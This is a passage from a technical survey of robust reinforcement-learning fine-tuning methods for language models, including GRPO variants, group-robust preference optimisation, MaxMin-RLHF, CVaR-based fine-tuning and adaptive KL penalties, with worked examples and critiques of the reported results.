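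Panaganti and colleagues' controller looks for the numbers of responses that maximise the average GRPO objective, rather than minimising this quantity directly. It applies a penalty μ per response, which rises when sampling exceeds the budget. But sampling more responses mainly makes the estimate of an average more precise and doesn't systematically raise the average. The team acknowledges that the variance guarantee would require feedback that estimates the variance. Their proof that noise falls as $1/n_b$ doesn't provide those estimates either, because it gives only a very loose upper bound on $v_b$.

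Still, compared with using four responses for every problem, the controller's choices lowered one estimate of the noise by 37% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 23% at 4 billion and 33% at 8 billion. The estimate uses the spread of losses within each bin, some of which comes from real differences between problems that extra responses cannot remove.

The team also reports that the 4-billion-parameter model at one point spent over 80% of its budget on bins that held less than 20% of the problems. With at most 12 responses per problem and a mean of 4, those bins could have received no more than 60% of the budget. The published figure probably adds up responses per problem across bins without weighting them by the number of problems in each bin.

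Reducing noise can also conflict with helping the hardest problems. The standard deviation of a binary reward is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.1 at 1%. If gradient noise is proportional to reward noise, the square-root rule gives the harder problem a fifth as many responses. But the harder problem needs more responses, since going from 4 to 12 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 3.9% to 11.4%.

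### Results for the difficulty bins

Panaganti and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They tested the methods only separately. The table gives pass@8 and the mean accuracy of single responses on MATH 500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | pass@8 | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
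| | MATH 500 | 50.6% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | pass@8 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| | MATH 500 | 72.1% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | pass@8 | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| | MATH 500 | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.9% |

Pass@8 improves by 5 to 7 percentage points (the paper's headline figures of 9% to 13% are relative gains). Each figure comes from a run's best checkpoint, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more. The figures measure overall performance, so they don't show whether the worst group improved.

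In a smaller experiment on the MATH dataset, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. A version of Prompt-GDRO with class-based groups reached 37.7%, but its weights concentrated on about 12 groups, whereas the standard version spread them over about 24.

### A bounded gap between tasks

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, use named tasks as their groups. Their goal is a high average with no task far behind the others. For $K$ tasks with mean returns $J_1,\dots,J_K$,

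$$\max_\theta\ \frac1K\sum_k J_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |J_k-J_j|\le\delta\ \text{ for every pair of tasks.}$$

Taken literally, this constraint permits levelling down. If a policy is 90% accurate on one task and 40% on another, and δ is 20 points, lowering the better task to 60% would satisfy it. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by softening the constraint. They give every pair of tasks a Lagrange multiplier, combine the multipliers into one weight $z_k$ per task, and require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1:

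$$\max_\theta\min_z\ \sum_k z_kJ_k+\frac{\delta}{2}\sum_k\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|.$$

With two tasks, this objective equals the average return when the gap between the tasks is at most δ, and the worse task's return plus δ/2 when the gap is larger. In the example, the objective is 40 + 10 = 50 points, and it stays at 50 if the better task drops to 60%, so lowering that task gains nothing. Setting δ to zero gives the worst-group objective.

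That extreme worked badly in practice. The training algorithm keeps moving weight away from every task that is ahead of the weighted average. In one run, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst. Countdown, an arithmetic task, received almost none for most of training, and the policy's average accuracy was lower as a result.

### Weights that take account of improvement

A low return can mean that a task is neglected, or that it is hard but improving quickly. To tell these apart, Ramesh and colleagues look for an update direction $d$ that improves even the tasks that benefit least:

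$$\max_d\min_z\ \sum_k z_k\langle\nabla J_k,d\rangle-\tfrac12\|d\|^2+\kappa\sum_k z_kJ_k.$$

The inner product is the improvement that a small step along $d$ would bring to task $k$, the squared term limits the step's size, and κ sets how much the current returns matter. (The paper calls this coefficient λ.) For given weights, the best direction is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients. Substituting it leaves

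$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k z_k\nabla J_k\Big\|^2+\kappa\sum_k z_kJ_k.$$

Suppose κ is zero and two tasks have perpendicular gradients of lengths 3 and 1. The best weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which improve both tasks at the same rate of 0.9. Equal weights would improve the first task nine times as fast as the second.

The derivative of the last expression with respect to $z_k$ is task $k$'s improvement plus $\kappa J_k$. The algorithm therefore measures how much each task's GRPO objective changes in an update, adds $\kappa$ times the task's reward, and shifts weight towards tasks where this sum is low. With a large $\kappa$, the algorithm is close to strict worst-task training. The limit $\delta$ does not appear in this procedure, so a developer can't use $\delta$ to guarantee a chosen gap.

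### Prompts that produce no gradient

A rollout set produces no gradient if its rewards are all equal, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also notes, so task weights may have little effect when most of a task's rollout sets are like this. Suppose a batch has 50 prompts from each of two tasks, and equal rewards eliminate 80% of the prompts in the first task and 20% in the second. Only 10 prompts from the first task and 40 from the second then contribute to the gradient, so the intended equal split becomes 20% to 80%.

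DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops such prompts and samples replacements. This fills the batch, but mostly with prompts from tasks that lose fewer. Ramesh and colleagues instead set a target number of usable prompts for each task before sampling. They oversample by up to a factor of five from tasks that usually lose many prompts, then draw more from any task that falls short of its target.

The test used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from examples. With adaptive weights but without the new sampler, ARC had a mean weight of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the usable batch. In another comparison, both versions dropped prompts and resampled, but only one enforced the proportions. Without enforcement, ARC had a weight of 63%, a share of 36% and an accuracy of 62.4%. With enforcement, its weight and share were both 43%, and its accuracy was 64.8%.

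The sampler restores a task's share of the gradient, but only through prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

### Results for task groups

In the main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC. They used 72 responses per prompt, far more than usual, and no KL penalty.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
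| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| New sampler with equal task weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method, with both the sampler and adaptive weights, reached 58.8% on the worst task. DAPO, which drops useless prompts and loosens the upper clipping limit but does not try to favour weak tasks, accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained over GRPO. Adaptive weights added about 4 points once the sampler was in place.

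Adaptive weights without the sampler came close to levelling down. The three tasks averaged 43.9% accuracy and the worst reached 41.9%, so the best can have reached at most 47.9%. Under plain GRPO, the two better tasks averaged about 63%. They did worse with adaptive weights because they received too little training, although none of the weights was negative.

The full method does better on average accuracy at equal training time. After 80 hours, a version with a slightly lower κ had an average accuracy of 60.6% and a worst-task accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 59.4% and 43.2% for DAPO and 53.7% and 34.5% for GRPO. Each step took about 10% longer than with DAPO, but the new method reached 50% on the worst task in 39 hours, while DAPO took 98.

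A second experiment split each of the three tasks into easy, medium and hard versions, making nine tasks. With κ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising κ consistently improved the worst task and lowered the average. At small values of κ, the policy did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Training on one kind of task after another reached at most 41.1% accuracy on the worst task, and the policy partly forgot the earlier kinds.

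The gain was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions. Worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with the new method. Lowering κ reduced the new method's worst-task accuracy to 33.1% but improved the average.

### Does the GRPO loss measure difficulty?

Prompt-GDRO scores a bin by its GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues argue is unsuitable for comparing groups. The loss is zero when the responses to a prompt are all wrong or all right, so a task the policy always fails can look the same as one it has mastered.

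The problem also arises when only some responses are correct, because the advantages in a rollout set always average zero. Before the policy is updated on its responses, the probability ratios all equal 1, so the loss (apart from the KL term) is zero whether one response in eight is correct or seven are. The loss moves away from zero only as the policy changes, and it then reflects how far the update has shifted probability towards the better responses.

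The theory of Prompt-GDRO describes a softened worst case over losses, but these losses don't track accuracy. In the reported training runs, the weights favoured bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, not the bin with the lowest pass@8. If Panaganti and colleagues recorded the loss during the update, Prompt-GDRO gave extra weight to bins that had made little progress. This is close to the improvement signal in Multi-Task GRPO, which is also measured as a change in the GRPO objective.

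For difficulty bins, it probably matters little in practice if the loss fails to identify the worst group. Multiplying an advantage of zero has no effect, so extra weight on problems the policy always fails would be wasted. Scoring the bins by pass rate would be easy and would identify the lowest bin correctly, but it would concentrate the weight where GRPO learns least. The improvement on MATH's worst group is evidence that the reweighting helped, even if the loss did not find that group.

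The objection matters more for named tasks, because their weights determine how many prompts the trainer samples from each. If a failing task looks finished, the trainer samples it less often, which makes a first success less likely.

Multi-Task GRPO partly shares this problem, because its improvement signal is also zero for both hopeless and mastered prompts, and only the reward term separates them. Ramesh and colleagues calculate that term from the current batch. If they do so after dropping prompts whose responses all receive the same reward, the calculation excludes complete failures and complete successes, and may understate the gap between tasks.

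### Rare domains and middling difficulty

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, use fixed formulas instead of an adaptive search for weak groups. They multiply each reward by two weights and then subtract the rollout set's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. One, the domain weight, is $\log(1+1/p_d)$, where $p_d$ is the domain's share of the training data. If one domain makes up 75% of the data and another 8.3%, this weighting reduces the ratio between them from nine to one to about three to one.

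The difficulty weight is 1 divided by the prompt's "self-consistency", which here means the fraction of answers that are correct rather than the usual agreement among answers. With large rollout sets, this weight changes the objective from the success rate $p$ to $\log p$, which strongly favours hard prompts.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues, who found that hard questions improve slowly under GRPO, weight them in the opposite way. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies a question's update by

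$$c\,\big[1-4(d-\tfrac12)^2\big]=4c\,d(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong answers and $c$ is the policy's average confidence in the tokens it wrote. Since $d(1-d)$ is the variance of a binary reward, the formula favours questions with high within-prompt reward variance. The table compares how much a small gain in success rate counts, relative to the same gain on a question with a 50% success rate. It assumes large rollout sets and equal confidence.

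| Success rate | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO | DISCO's difficulty weight | CoDaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 87.5% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both methods nevertheless have reported gains over GRPO. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues trained six small models on 4,000 examples each, with one domain making up three-quarters of the data, and averaged accuracy over five test sets. DISCO had the best average on five of the six models. Its largest gain was on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it did slightly worse, at 64.91% against 64.97%.

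The gains came mainly from rare domains. When most of the data were open-domain questions, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at classifying film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6%. When most were mathematics problems, its accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 58.9% to 55.2%. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, either of the two weights alone did slightly worse than GRPO (46.1% and 45.9% against 46.2%), but together they reached 47.8%, which is hard to explain.

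CoDaPO also changes the sampling, using half of the training budget for fresh responses to the four highest-valued questions in each batch of 16. Zhou, Lu and colleagues argue that repeated attempts help the policy discover correct answers to hard questions. But a question with no correct answer among its first eight responses has a value of zero, so CoDaPO will rarely select it, and the extra attempts go mostly to questions that the policy has already solved at least once.

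CoDaPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 39.1% to 41.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.6% to 46.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On three of those benchmarks, the weighting raised the smaller model's average from 30.4% to 31.5%, and the sampling raised it to 32.8%. The choice of weighting formula seems to matter less. With the same confidence factor, formulas that favoured hard, easy and medium-difficulty questions scored 31.1%, 31.7% and 32.0% respectively. Zhou, Lu and colleagues measured averages across benchmarks, so their results do not show whether CoDaPO helps the group on which a policy performs worst.

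### Using these methods with a learned reward model

All four teams used automatic checks to assign rewards. Ramesh and colleagues and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues both describe other kinds of reward as an open question. Some parts of their methods should transfer to those rewards more easily than others.

DISCO's domain weights depend only on how common each domain is, so they can be computed without rewards. The square-root rule depends only on the noise in the gradient, which does not change if the reward model adds a constant to every score for a prompt. However, extra responses average out sampling noise but not the reward model's errors, and they give the policy more chances to find a response that exploits those errors.

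Difficulty bins need a definition of success, but a learned score has no natural pass mark and may not be comparable across prompts. One substitute would be the share of the policy's responses that outscore the reference policy's response to the same prompt, since any constant added to all of that prompt's scores would cancel. Multi-Task GRPO's improvement signal has a similar benefit because it uses standardised advantages. But its reward term compares tasks directly, so a task could gain weight just because the reward model gives it low scores. A task on which the policy had learned to exploit the reward model would appear to be doing well and would lose weight.

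DISCO's difficulty weight would fail with learned reward scores. These can be negative, and dividing by a negative mean would reverse the update, making the better responses less likely.

Dropping prompts whose responses all receive equal rewards would also achieve little with a reward model, because learned scores are rarely exactly equal. The nine-task experiment of Ramesh and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. A wrong answer earned 0.1 if it was correctly formatted and 0 otherwise, so the filter kept prompts whose responses differed only in format. If eight answers are all wrong and only one is badly formatted, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them the same advantages it would give seven correct answers and one wrong one. A filter for learned rewards would need a minimum spread high enough to exclude differences that are probably just errors in the reward model.

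## Annotator groups, worst outcomes and shifted data

Difficulty bins and named tasks both group prompts. People can also disagree about two responses to the same prompt, and reweighting prompts cannot resolve that disagreement. Other worst-case objectives protect groups of people, guard against a policy's worst responses, or guard against a change in the prompts it receives.

### Preferences that differ between people

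Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They call the method group robust preference optimisation. (They shorten this to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation.)

DPO writes a response's reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

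$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Before training, $h$ is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 at β = 0.1.

The robust version minimises the highest group loss, using exponential weights like those of group DRO. It assumes that the groups are known and adds the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can give a Nigerian and a Japanese respondent different answers to the same question.

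Naming the group also limits what the worst-group objective can achieve, because a fully flexible policy could then give every group its ideal responses at once, and reweighting would not help the worst-off group further. Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the optimal policy doesn't change if the worst-group objective applies only to the step that maximises reward. They therefore apply it to the loss on human comparisons, but similar reasoning holds there, since with enough data and a flexible enough policy, minimising the average loss would also minimise every group's loss. The weights help in practice because groups share a limited set of parameters and a limited training run.

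The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with that of identity preference optimisation, a DPO variant, which is $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. This gives $h$ a finite target, whereas DPO keeps pushing it up when the data always favour the same response.

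Over five runs, the robust version had better accuracy and lower loss on its worst country than the ordinary version. It shifted weight towards the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order above. Both countries have more data than India or China, so giving extra weight to small groups would not have favoured them. The model had already done poorly on both before preference training.

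The experiment tested on a held-out tenth of the questions from the same five countries, about 31 to 71 per country, so it did not test an unseen country. Training on the most popular answer also ignores disagreement within a country, so a view that 40% of Egyptians hold may never count as preferred.

To limit the cost to the average, Ramesh and colleagues propose minimising

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g,$$

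where the $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights and χ sets the balance. With two equally weighted groups and χ = 0.4, the worse group gets a weight of 0.7. On synthetic data, raising χ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. They did not repeat this test with the language model.

The synthetic experiments also separate two reasons a group might do badly, its small size and its difficulty. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the robust method. When they also differed in difficulty, the robust method did clearly better. In some settings, however, robust identity preference optimisation chose actions further from the best available than the ordinary version did, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

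### A reward model for each group

If the policy does not know who is asking, a single reward model averages the groups' preferences. If 80% of annotators prefer response 1 with probability 0.9 and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1, the fitted probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is 0.16 away from the majority's preference and 0.64 from the minority's. The reward model ranks the responses in the opposite order to the minority, and more data from the same population would not correct this.

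In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) formalise this as what they call an impossibility result. For each group, they compare the best return it could get from its own policy with the return it gets from a policy trained on the averaged reward. They prove a lower bound on the gap, and the bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

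Their remedy is to train a reward model for each group and then a single policy that maximises the lowest group return. This policy generally leaves a gap too. Suppose the majority, 80% of the population, scores response 1 at 1 and response 2 at −1, while the minority scores them the other way round. With no KL penalty, the max-min policy gives each response half the time, so both groups get a return of 0, although each could get 1 from its own policy. Always giving response 1 would lower the minority's return to −1 but raise the population's average from 0 to 0.6.

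The method requires the number of groups and a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no group labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 annotators, split evenly between two groups and simulated by GPT-4 from written preferences. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right group. Real people are probably less consistent, and their preferences may not form two clear groups.

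At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest return and makes a PPO update on that group's reward. Each group has its own reward model, so an arbitrary offset in one model's scores could make its group appear worst off throughout training unless a baseline removes the offset.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A policy trained with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. The compromise was easy because the two preferences are compatible.

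The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of opposing preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the untuned model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Preference pair | Max-min policy | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| P1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
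| P2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| P3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The max-min policy beats the 10:1 baseline by 10 to 15 points on the minority. But its reward models were apparently trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the gain is 8 points for one group and at most 3 for the others. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. Neither group's win rate fell, so there is no sign that the method lowers the average. The test prompts came from a different collection from the training prompts, but the preferences were the same.

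The harm from group imbalance was clearest in the reward model. With groups of equal size, its accuracy was 66.8% on one group and 70.4% on the other. At a 10:1 ratio, it was 71.6% on the majority and 42.0% on the minority, which is worse than guessing.

### Personalised GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, trace unequal treatment to a later step, in which GRPO standardises rewards within a rollout set. They argue that this ignores differences between users and favours common or easily satisfied preferences. Their method, personalised GRPO, keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all past rewards for each preference group, and uses them instead:

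$$\tilde A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_p}+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\mu_G$ is the mean of the rollout set.

The first term on the right is GRPO's advantage with a different divisor, so prompts whose responses vary more than usual for the group count for more. The second term is the same for every response in the set, so it doesn't favour one over another. With large sets its effect nearly cancels over many samples, but it adds gradient variance. For example, if a group usually succeeds 30% of the time and all eight responses to an easy prompt succeed, each gets an advantage of about 1.5, whereas GRPO would give them zero.

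The argument that GRPO disadvantages minorities is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a majority whose rewards average about 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average about 0.3. Subtracting a shared mean would make nearly all of the minority's responses look worse than average. But in their algorithm each rollout set belongs to one user and one prompt, so GRPO never compares the two groups' rewards, and subtracting each set's mean removes the difference between their averages.

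They also calculate that GRPO's advantages have an average size of 1.0 for a preference satisfied half the time and 0.6 for one satisfied 10% or 90% of the time. However, if every prompt in a group has the same success rate, the group's mean and standard deviation match those of a large rollout set, so Personalised GRPO gives the same advantages. The two methods differ only when success rates vary within a group or rollout sets are small.

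The experiments give it more support. In one, Qwen3-8B used a user's profile and viewing history to predict which of four films the user would watch next. Wang and colleagues divided users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
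| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Variational preference learning infers hidden preferences instead of using clusters. Personalised GRPO raised average accuracy by 3.8 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.2, so most of its benefit went to users in general. In another of the paper's comparisons, also with four films, the two methods scored 65.8% and 63.8%, a gain about half as large.

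Personalised GRPO assumes that group membership is known during training and does not change. The gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, so accurate clusters matter. They also trained the policies on lists of four films and tested them on lists of up to 11. Accuracy fell for both methods, but personalised GRPO stayed ahead. This shift is mild, since the films and the kind of user stayed the same.

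### The worst outcomes

A policy can also do badly on a small share of responses that do not belong to any recognisable group. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this as the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. Take ten equally likely returns:

−6, −2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5.

The ten returns have a mean of 1. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is −4, the mean of the two lowest returns. At α = 0.5 it is −1.2, and at α = 1 it equals the mean of all ten. Value at risk, an older measure from finance, is only the threshold of the tail, which is −2 at α = 0.2. If the worst return fell from −6 to −16, the threshold would stay at −2 but the CVaR would drop to −9.

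*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) uses CVaR to reduce toxic or negative text. After the policy responds to a batch of prompts, the method discards the highest-return responses and makes a PPO update on the rest. Early in training it uses the whole batch, because a policy trained only on its worst responses has no good ones to learn from. It then gradually reduces the share of the batch it keeps to a chosen value α.

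They tested this mainly on GPT-2, with prompts taken from film reviews and online comments. The policy had to continue a review positively or a comment without toxicity. The table gives mean scores on the worst test prompts, where higher is better. (The film review and toxicity scores use different scales.)

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
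| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between three training runs. The film review result is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 between runs, and GPT-J had only one run. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the average score over all prompts also improved, even though training concentrated on the tail. However, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews with GPT-2. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the reward and the perplexity.

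A response can earn a positive score without following from its prompt. In one sample, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and ended with "The acting". The risk-averse policy continued "was fantastic and I loved." and received a positive score. Training on the lowest scores also gives more influence to the reward model's errors. If the return of −6 in the example belonged to a good response that the reward model had scored too low, half of the tail at α = 0.2 would be there by mistake.

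Chaudhary and colleagues take the tail across the whole batch. Suppose one prompt's responses have returns of −2 and −1, and another's have returns of 1 and 4. At α = 0.5, the policy trains on both responses to the first prompt and none to the second. The method therefore partly serves to give more weight to difficult prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the tail within each prompt, which in this example gives −2 and 1. Their objective pushes the policy to avoid its own worst responses to every prompt. They also train one policy for many values of α, so that a user can choose the degree of caution when using the model. To avoid sorting responses, they write the CVaR of a return $R$ as

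$$\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

With α = 0.2 and η = −2, one of the ten returns falls below the threshold, by 4. The average shortfall over all ten is 0.4, so the CVaR is −2 − 0.4/0.2 = −4. A small network learns to predict the best η for each prompt and α while the policy trains. The policy adjusts to α through a few extra parameters, about 1% of the total in the main experiments.

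Those experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with additional tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. The table compares their policy with versions of Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each trained at a single α. Each score is the CVaR at the level in the second column.

| Task | α in the test | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 | Trained at the test's α | One adjustable policy |
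|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful responses | 0.2 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.58 | 8.54 |
| Avoiding harmful responses | 0.8 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.21 | 9.19 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The adjustable policy nearly matches separate policies trained for each level of α. But on the harm task, the policy trained at α = 0.1 does almost as well at both levels, so there is little reason to adjust α. It also beats the policy trained at 0.9 when both are tested at 0.8. The film review task shows the expected trade-off, with caution lowering the score by about a tenth of a point at α = 0.8. The standard deviations on that task are 0.19 to 0.26, so the smaller differences mean little.

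The scores come from the same kind of reward or cost model that guides the training. As a check, Liu and colleagues asked another language model to judge safety. On the harm task, it preferred the separately trained policies to the adjustable one in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons, which agrees with the small differences in the table. The held-out values of α test whether the control works smoothly, not whether the policy is safe on new kinds of prompt.

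### Prompts unlike the training data

CVaR also describes a worst case over changes in the data. Suppose the ten returns above are the policy's mean returns on ten equally common prompts, and an adversary may make any prompt up to $1/\alpha$ times as common. At α = 0.2, each prompt's share can rise from 10% to 50%. The adversary puts all the weight on the two worst prompts, which lowers the overall mean to −4, the same value as the CVaR.

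Distributionally robust RLHF, introduced in 2025, limits the adversary by a distance. It considers every distribution of prompts within a set distance of the training distribution and optimises for the worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[J_x(\pi)\big],$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $J_x$ is the return on prompt $x$ and δ is the permitted distance. The developer does not have to name any groups, but has to choose the distance and its size, which amounts to guessing how far future prompts will differ.

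What the adversary can do depends on the distance used. Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. With δ = 0.1 and the same ten prompts, the worst change moves 10% of the probability from the prompt with return 5 to the one with return −6, and the mean falls from 1 to −0.1. With KL divergence, the adversary uses exponential weights, as in the softened worst-group objective. For small δ, the worst mean is approximately the ordinary mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times the standard deviation across prompts. Here the standard deviation is 3, so δ = 0.02 lowers the mean from 1 to about 0.4. This is again close to a penalty on variance, with each prompt as its own group.

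If the reward model's scores are wrong on prompts that were rare in the preference data, a policy trained for the worst mixture of prompts will optimise those wrong scores. Robust RLHF therefore also fits the reward model to the worst nearby mixture of comparisons.

The earlier result about named groups also applies to prompts. The best response to one prompt does not depend on how common other prompts are, so a fully flexible policy with correct rewards would need no protection from a change in the mix of prompts. The robust objective can help when the policy has too few parameters or too little training to do well on every prompt, or when the reward model fits some prompts badly.

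Reweighting the training prompts can't add a prompt that never appeared in them, and a KL limit excludes such prompts because the divergence would be infinite. A limit on Wasserstein distance allows them, because this distance measures how much probability must move and how far. Slightly rewording many prompts is therefore a small change, even if none of the new wordings occurred in training. This requires a measure of distance between texts, and a poor one may place two requests close together when they need very different answers.

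A larger set of possible prompts makes the worst case more pessimistic. The adversary can choose prompts on which every policy does badly, and optimising for those prompts then yields small gains on them but worse performance on other prompts. The invented returns below illustrate this.

| | Ordinary prompts | Very hard prompts | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
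| Policy B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best achievable | 8 | 2 | | |

Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets. If policy B scores 4 points lower than policy A on ordinary prompts but 1 point higher on very hard ones, worst-case return favours B, while worst-case regret favours A. Wasserstein regret optimisation, from May 2026, minimises worst-case regret for this reason.

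Any constant that the reward model adds to all of a prompt's scores also cancels from the regret. The identity used earlier to derive the optimal policy π* implies that the regret on a prompt under a KL penalty equals β KL(π‖π*).

Trainers have to estimate the best achievable return from samples, because calculating it from the reward model requires $Z$, a sum over all possible responses. An error in the reward model can also inflate this return. If the model gives a very high score to one bad response, the apparent regret on that prompt is large until the policy learns to produce that response, so minimising regret encourages reward hacking.

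## KL coefficients that adapt during training

The worst-case objectives above change how much each prompt, group or response counts, while other methods change the KL coefficient β. As shown earlier, a single β yields the most total reward for a given total divergence, but only if the rewards are accurate and training reaches its optimum. Researchers who vary β usually doubt one of these conditions. Some want a stronger penalty where the policy might exploit the reward, and others want a weaker one where the penalty slows learning.

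### One coefficient for the whole run

Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to vary β. Models that they trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after every batch to reach it:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

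Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the formula clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per step and would double in about 35 steps at that rate. A divergence of 30 nats would raise β no faster, while one of 6.3 nats would raise it by only 0.5% per step. Ziegler and colleagues trained for about 2,000 steps on their writing-style tasks, so the controller had time to adjust β many times.

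A KL target is easier to reuse with a different reward model than a value of β. If all the rewards double, the controller settles on twice the β and the resulting policy is the same. But the controller still applies the same β to every prompt, so it doesn't change how the divergence is divided among them.

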